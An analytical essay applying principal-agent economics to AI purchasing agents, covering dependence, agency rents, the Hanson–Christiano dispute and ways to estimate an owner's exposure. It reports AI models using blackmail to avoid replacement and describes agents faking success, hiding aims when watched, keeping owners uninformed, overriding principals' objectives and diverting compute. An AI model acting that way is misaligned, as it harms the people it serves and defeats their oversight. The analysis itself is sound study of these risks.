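Whether the owner has delegated purchasing or lost control of it depends partly on whether she can still buy well without the agent. Suppose she spent $10,000 a month before she had the agent and spends $9,000 with its advice. If she switches it off and her spending returns to $10,000, she has lost only the benefit of its help. If her spending rises to $11,000 and prices haven't changed, relying on the agent has made her $1,000 a month worse at purchasing. She may have decided that the help was worth it, as the sailor did with GPS, but she now depends on the agent more than she did at the start.

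It also matters whether an owner notices bad advice. Suppose two owners each follow 80% of their agents' ordinary recommendations, and a researcher secretly adds ten recommendations for an overpriced supplier. One owner rejects nine of the ten, and the other rejects two. They look equally reliant from their ordinary decisions, but the second owner rejects the bad advice no more often than ordinary advice, so her freedom to refuse gives her very little protection.

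Asking people whether they could spot mistakes is a poor substitute for this test. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times about their confidence in solving problems and in checking AI answers. In the last survey, their confidence in checking answers to complex problems was 59.1%. But someone who has stopped noticing errors has no obvious reason to feel less confident.

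Finally, an owner has to be able to stop using her agent. A researcher could offer owners a month without their agents, with enough notice to prepare, and record who accepts and how they manage. Refusing wouldn't prove that an owner had lost power, since people also refuse to give up useful tools. A clearer sign would be an owner who tries to stop but goes back because she can no longer run her purchasing alone.

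## How much an AI agent can extract from its principal

An owner who can no longer manage her purchasing without her agent is in a weak position if the agent starts to cost her more than it should. Economists call what the agent gains from this position an agency rent, which is anything it receives beyond the minimum it would need to take the job. Two writers disagreed in 2019 over whether AI agents could gain so much influence this way that people would end up worse off.

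### The dispute between Hanson and Christiano

In *What Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described two ways people might lose control. In the first, machine learning helps people much more with goals that are easy to measure than with those that aren't. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by suppressing complaints, and a system that learns by trial and error will use whichever lowers the number. Investors' wealth might likewise grow on paper while they lose effective control over resources.

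In the second, training produces systems that seek influence for themselves. Such a system would perform well in training because that is a good way to gain influence. Christiano was partly reassured that training changes systems gradually, so a system might have roughly the right goals before it was sophisticated enough to fake them. He still thought influence-seeking "very plausible". He expected these systems to be useful and look harmless until people could no longer recover from many of them failing at once.

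The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that this was a claim about agents, which economists already know a lot about. He thought it plausible that rents and losses grow roughly in proportion to the activity. Suppose agents produce 100 for their principals and keep 10 in rent. If they become twice as productive, they produce 200 and keep 20, and the principals' share rises from 90 to 180. The principals would be worse off than before only if they lost more than 110 of the 200. Hanson knew of no economic research that supported this, and he thought the burden of argument was on anyone who expected it.

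He added that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so as smart as possible, yet still find that the agents' rents are modest. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubted that more capable advisers would leave the child worse off.

In 2020, researchers trying to settle the dispute with principal-agent economics asked Christiano whether his scenario required unusually large rents. He said it didn't, because ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer, and the serious harm would come later, if those systems came into conflict with people. He compared this to China's rise, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict.

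If that is the worry, we can use economics to estimate how much AI agents would receive, but not what they would do with it. Even modest rents could matter if the agents saved them. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, AI agents keep 5 and save all of it, and people save a tenth of their 95. The agents would then account for about a third of all new saving (5 out of 14.5). Hanson accepts that AI systems might earn income, accumulate capital and eventually control most of it. He regards that as a separate and well-known concern, because it would happen even if every agent did its job perfectly.

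### Deriving the rent

*Microeconomics 2* (2012), a set of lecture notes from the Toulouse School of Economics, derives the rent in a simple model. A principal hires an agent for a job that either succeeds or fails. She can see the result but not whether the agent made an effort. The agent doesn't mind risk, would earn 0 elsewhere, and can't be paid less than 0.

Suppose effort costs the agent 10 and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. If the principal could see the effort, she would pay 10 for it and the agent would have no rent. Since she can't, she pays an amount *b* for success and nothing for failure. The agent expects 0.8*b* − 10 if it makes the effort and 0.4*b* if it doesn't, so it makes the effort only if

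0.8*b* − 10 ≥ 0.4*b*.

The payment must therefore be at least 10/0.4 = 25. The agent then receives 0.8 × 25 = 20 on average and spends 10 on effort, which leaves a rent of 10. In general, if effort costs *c* and the chance of success is *p* with effort and *q* without it,

payment on success = *c*/(*p* − *q*)

rent = *q* × *c*/(*p* − *q*).

The rent equals what the agent could expect to earn without effort (0.4 × 25 = 10), because the principal has to make working at least as attractive as not working. If the chance of success without effort falls to 0.2, the payment drops to 10/0.6, or about 16.7, and the rent to about 3.3.

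The agent gets a rent only because the principal can't charge it for failure. If the agent could pay a non-refundable deposit of 10 and still receive 25 for success, it would gain 20 − 10 − 10 = 0 on average and would still have a reason to work. *Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, explains that hidden effort alone causes no inefficiency if the agent doesn't mind risk, but firms often can't make a manager bear all the risk. An AI agent with no money of its own can't pay a deposit.

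A principal can also lose value that the agent doesn't gain. Suppose success is worth 40 to her. If she could see the effort, she would get 0.8 × 40 − 10 = 22. With hidden effort, paying for success leaves her 32 − 20 = 12, while paying nothing gives her a 0.4 chance of success, worth 16. So she pays nothing and is 6 worse off than if she could see the effort, although the agent's rent is 0. Hanson calls this kind of loss agency failure, as distinct from rent, and an assessor who looked only at what agents receive would miss it.

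### What moves the rent

The table shows how the payment and the rent change when one feature of the original example changes.

| Change | Payment on success | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 10 |
| Success without effort is rarer (0.2) | 16.7 | 3.3 |
| The principal misreads one result in ten | 31.3 | 13.1 |
| She also inspects the work | 16.7 | 2 |
| Effort costs the agent half as much | 12.5 | 5 |
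| Success without effort is more common (0.6) | 50 | 30 |

Noisy results raise the rent because they make effort harder to distinguish from luck. The inspection in the table passes 90% of jobs done with effort and 30% of jobs done without it, and the principal pays only if the job succeeds and passes. The inspection cuts the rent by 8, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than 8 per job. *Microeconomics 2* shows that any such signal reduces the rent, as long as effort changes the chance of getting that signal.

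Inspecting an AI agent's work may take a lot of time. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, point out that people have no practical reason to monitor an agent if monitoring takes longer than doing the task themselves. They also note that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. When they wrote, AI agents could complete tasks that take people about five hours. In May 2026, METR estimated that one newer model could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours.

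Private information can give an agent a rent, meaning pay above what the job costs it, before the work begins. Suppose a job costs some agents $5 and others $10, and the principal can't tell which kind she is hiring. To be sure that someone accepts, she has to offer $10, and an agent whose cost is $5 keeps the other $5.

Complex tasks also tend to produce larger rents. *Endogenous Agency Problems and the Dynamics of Rents* (Biais and Landier, 2020) models these tasks as potentially more productive too, so agents prefer to learn complex skills. Competition from older agents only partly limits rents, because younger agents have longer careers ahead of them and are easier to motivate. In the model, complexity and rents gradually rise from one generation to the next.

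Competition doesn't eliminate the rent in the simple model, because an agent can't win the job just by asking for less. If it offered to work for a payment of 20, it would expect 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 6 from making the effort and 0.4 × 20 = 8 from shirking. It would therefore shirk, so the principal should reject the offer. Competition helps her mainly by letting her choose an agent whose work is easier to check.

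The last two rows of the table show what Hanson and Christiano disagree about. A more capable agent may find the work easier, and if its costs halve, so does the rent. But it may also be better at making an unfinished job look like a success. If it could do that 60% of the time, the rent would triple to 30, and it would still be 15 if the agent's costs also halved. Economists model perfectly rational agents as choosing the best action from a fixed list. Their results therefore support Hanson about agents that choose better, but provide little evidence about agents that discover new ways to look successful.

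A principal who noticed that her agents were faking success could stop paying for their work, which would limit their rent. She would still have lost a useful service, and in Christiano's account she might not notice the faking.

### Control without extra pay

An agent can also gain control while its pay stays the same. In the main version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent gets a fixed wage equal to the least it would accept, so it earns no monetary rent. It still has real authority whenever it is informed and the principal knows too little to overrule it.

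Suppose the owner's favourite option is worth 100 to her and the agent's favourite is worth 60 to her on average. She investigates in one month out of five, and the agent always knows the market. Ignoring the cost of investigating, she gets 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68 a month on average. She loses 32 a month to the agent's preferences, compared with being fully informed, and this loss would not appear in the agent's wages. Aghion and Tirole call the agent's gain a private benefit. It might be perks or useful experience for a human manager, and for an AI agent it would be a result that suits its goal.

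An agent with aims of its own may also have a reason to keep the owner uninformed. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed owner picks her own favourite option, which gives the agent a fraction β of the benefit it would get from its own choice. The agent gains from making her investigation easier only if β is greater than the probability that the agent itself is informed. An agent that always knows the market therefore never gains by helping her check. Reports that are consistently hard to verify, when clearer ones would be easy to write, are some evidence of a conflict of interest.

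They also consider a principal who lets the agent act first and can reverse its decisions at a cost. She overrules it only when the mistake would cost her more than reversing it. If cancelling an order costs the owner under DELEGATION $300, she will accept any order less than $300 worse than the best one. Over 12 months, she could lose almost $3,600 this way, even if she checked every order and never made a mistake herself.

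Aghion and Tirole's main argument for delegating is that agents investigate more when their principals can't overrule them. This argument is probably weaker for AI agents. An employee may stop researching suppliers if his boss keeps ignoring him, but the amount of research an AI agent does depends largely on its instructions and computing time.

Christiano imagines military leaders who give an order to an automated force and find that it ignores them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal can always get her way once she is informed, so the model explains why people might stop using their authority but not how they could lose the ability to enforce it.

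### Contracts that may not hold

Most principal-agent models assume that a court will enforce the contract, but a court can't fine an AI agent that owns nothing. Defenders of Hanson's position can reply that people would stop using agents they couldn't hold to a contract. They can also say that an AI agent's training and permissions bind it without a court.

Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear what counts as a contract with an AI system. They suggest treating its public release as the moment it is hired. A system that hid bad aims before release would be like a used-car seller who hides a fault, and one that withheld information afterwards would be like an employee who shirks. These comparisons fit the economics, but they don't show that developers can detect either kind of behavior.

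Contracts can also hold without a court if both sides want to keep dealing with each other, and the rent then helps the principal. Suppose an agent would receive a rent of 10 every month, starting next month, and its monthly discount factor is 0.9. Those future rents are worth 10 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 90 today. If the agent would lose the job for stealing, it has no reason to steal anything worth less than 90. But if it expects its developer to retire it after two more months, its future rents are worth only 9 + 8.1 = 17.1. An AI model near the end of its service would therefore be harder to motivate, like the older agents in Biais and Landier's model.

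This calculation also assumes that the agent would accept losing the job. Rauba and colleagues cite tests in which Anthropic placed AI models in simulated companies. In at least some cases, models from every developer tested took harmful actions such as blackmail when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Because the tests left the models no harmless alternative, they can't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. But they suggest that the threat of replacement, which is supposed to restrain an agent, could sometimes lead it to cause harm.

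### Dangers the principal hasn't thought of

Nearly all principal-agent models assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Suppose a business owner doesn't, and pays her AI purchasing agent a bonus for low prices, expecting it to bargain harder. The agent discovers that orders cost less without insurance, which she never thought to require. The bonus now rewards the agent for leaving orders uninsured, and a larger bonus would make the problem worse.

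An economist could easily model this, but the result would follow almost directly from the assumption that the owner hadn't thought of insurance. The model wouldn't show how often principals overlook something important, which is what people worried about AI want to know.

Hanson replies that ordinary principals are unaware of many things too. He argues that economists would have had good reason to write better models if those that leave out this unawareness had failed to explain a large share of real agency problems. He thinks anyone who expects AI to be different should explain why the principal's ignorance would be different in kind or much greater.

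This is a reasonable demand, and the usual answer is that AI agents may become far more capable than the people they work for. The researchers who consulted Christiano in 2020 found only two models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Hanson's example of the child monarch is a better guide than a model with two equally rational parties, but it doesn't clearly support his view. Advisers have sometimes deposed child rulers, but they have deposed adults too, so one would need to know whether children lost their thrones more often. A young king could also have been safe because rival courtiers watched each other, in which case the example shows that competition protects a ruler, not that clever advisers are harmless.

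### Who collects an AI agent's rent

In the simple model, the agent keeps the rent, but an AI agent may not own what it earns. Suppose a developer charges the owner 20 on average for a job that needs 10 worth of computing time. The developer could save the 10 by running a cheaper AI model, and the owner would have trouble noticing. In this case the developer is the agent in the economic sense, computing time is the hidden effort, and the rent of 10 goes to the developer's shareholders.

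This supports Hanson, because a developer is an ordinary firm with assets, a reputation and a legal address, which makes it much more realistic to assume that contracts hold. He has also pointed out that slave owners took most of what slaves earned above subsistence, and that the owners of AI systems could likewise take most of the wealth those systems produce. In that case, AI agents would not become rich, however large the rents were.

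A few developers could still gain a great deal of influence over other people if they collected rents from millions of principals. A platform that connects agents with sellers could also charge suppliers for favourable treatment. Suppose supplier B charges $200 more than supplier A for the same order and pays the platform $150 whenever the agent recommends B. The principal loses $200, the platform gains $150 and B keeps the other $50, while the AI system gains nothing.

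A model can also act on its developer's preferences while working for a customer, without any payment. A comment on Hanson's post describes a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson, who gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task. Both models overrode their principal's objectives. GPT-3.5's behaviour varied more with what the principal could see, while GPT-4 adhered more rigidly to the values it had acquired in training. Both models are now very old, so we can't infer from the result how often current agents do this, but it shows that an agent can serve someone other than its user without having any independent aims.

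Legal scholars are studying who should be held responsible for such conduct. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies principal-agent economics and the common law of agency to AI systems that carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) uses the same framework to examine liability when people delegate work to agents built on language models. If the law made developers pay for losses their agents caused, that liability would act somewhat like the deposit the agents can't pay, and so reduce the rent.

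Some AI agents might still collect a rent themselves. An agent that needs 70 hours of computing time for its work but gets 100 could use the other 30 for its own purposes. The gain would last only if the agent could store what it took, for instance by saving files, buying services or building goodwill with people who could help it later. An agent can't accumulate anything if its owner deletes it after each task and no record remains.

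### Whether copies compete

A thousand copies of one AI model may behave more like a single supplier than like a thousand rivals. Competition may therefore fail to keep rents low, even though developers can copy an AI agent far more easily than a firm can train another employee. Hanson's list of things that make agency problems harder includes agents who are more unique and agents who can easily coordinate.

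The inspection cut the rent from 10 to 2. But if the inspector is a copy of the agent and passes 90% of jobs whether or not the agent made an effort, its verdict gives the principal no information about effort, and the rent goes back up to 10. A shared blind spot would have this effect even if the copies didn't conspire.

Hanson's side has two good replies. A principal can buy from another developer, whose model may have different faults. She can also test a copy of the agent thousands of times before hiring it, which she could not do with a human applicant. She would learn a lot about how often the agent succeeds with and without effort, which would reduce its private information.

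Testing works less well if an agent behaves differently when it is being watched. Rauba and colleagues argue that it is rational for an agent to hide its aims if they conflict with the principal's, she can't see everything it does, and it knows when she is checking. They don't estimate how much principals would lose. They recommend limiting what the agent can bring about and rewarding it for doing what the principal wants, both of which are remedies from economics. The list of two permitted suppliers under DELEGATION is an example of the first. Rewards are less certain to work, because it isn't obvious what an AI agent wants.

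### Estimating the principal's exposure

To measure how much an agent can extract from its principal, an assessor would need to estimate the agent's rent, the share of decisions it effectively makes, and the cost of replacing it.

The assessor should list everyone who might receive a rent, including the system, its developer and any platform in between. If the owner pays $150 a month for an agent that costs $60 to run, the developer receives $90 above the running cost. Only part of that is an agency rent. The rest may repay the cost of training the model or reflect a lack of competitors, and would remain even if the owner could see everything the agent did. A trial could help separate the agency rent from the rest. If a cheap audit of the agent's work leads to better results at the same price, or the same results at a lower price, the improvement is an estimate of how much the owner had been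 losing because she couldn't observe the agent's effort. The assessor should also look for commissions from suppliers and for computing time that the task doesn't explain.

An assessor could estimate the agent's share of decisions by sampling past decisions and checking how often the principal knew enough to choose differently. Records of approvals aren't enough, because people sometimes approve actions without reading them. The assessor should also weight each decision by its stakes. An agent that decides 95% of a firm's orders may control only a tenth of its spending if the owner studies the large orders herself.

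The cost of replacement depends on the owner's outside options. Suppose the agent saves her $1,000 a month compared with buying alone. A rival agent would save her $700, and switching would cost $1,200, or $100 a month if she spreads it over a year. She would therefore save $600 a month by switching, so whoever controls the present agent could take up to $400 a month more from her before she had a reason to leave. If there were no rival, the limit would be $1,000. If she had also become worse at purchasing, so that buying alone would now cost her another $1,000 a month, the limit would be $2,000.

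These estimates can differ widely for the same agent. A free assistant might collect no rent but make most of its user's purchasing decisions and be hard to leave. Its developer could start charging at any time, so an assessor should measure how hard it is to leave before the user comes to depend on the assistant, and again while switching is still practical.
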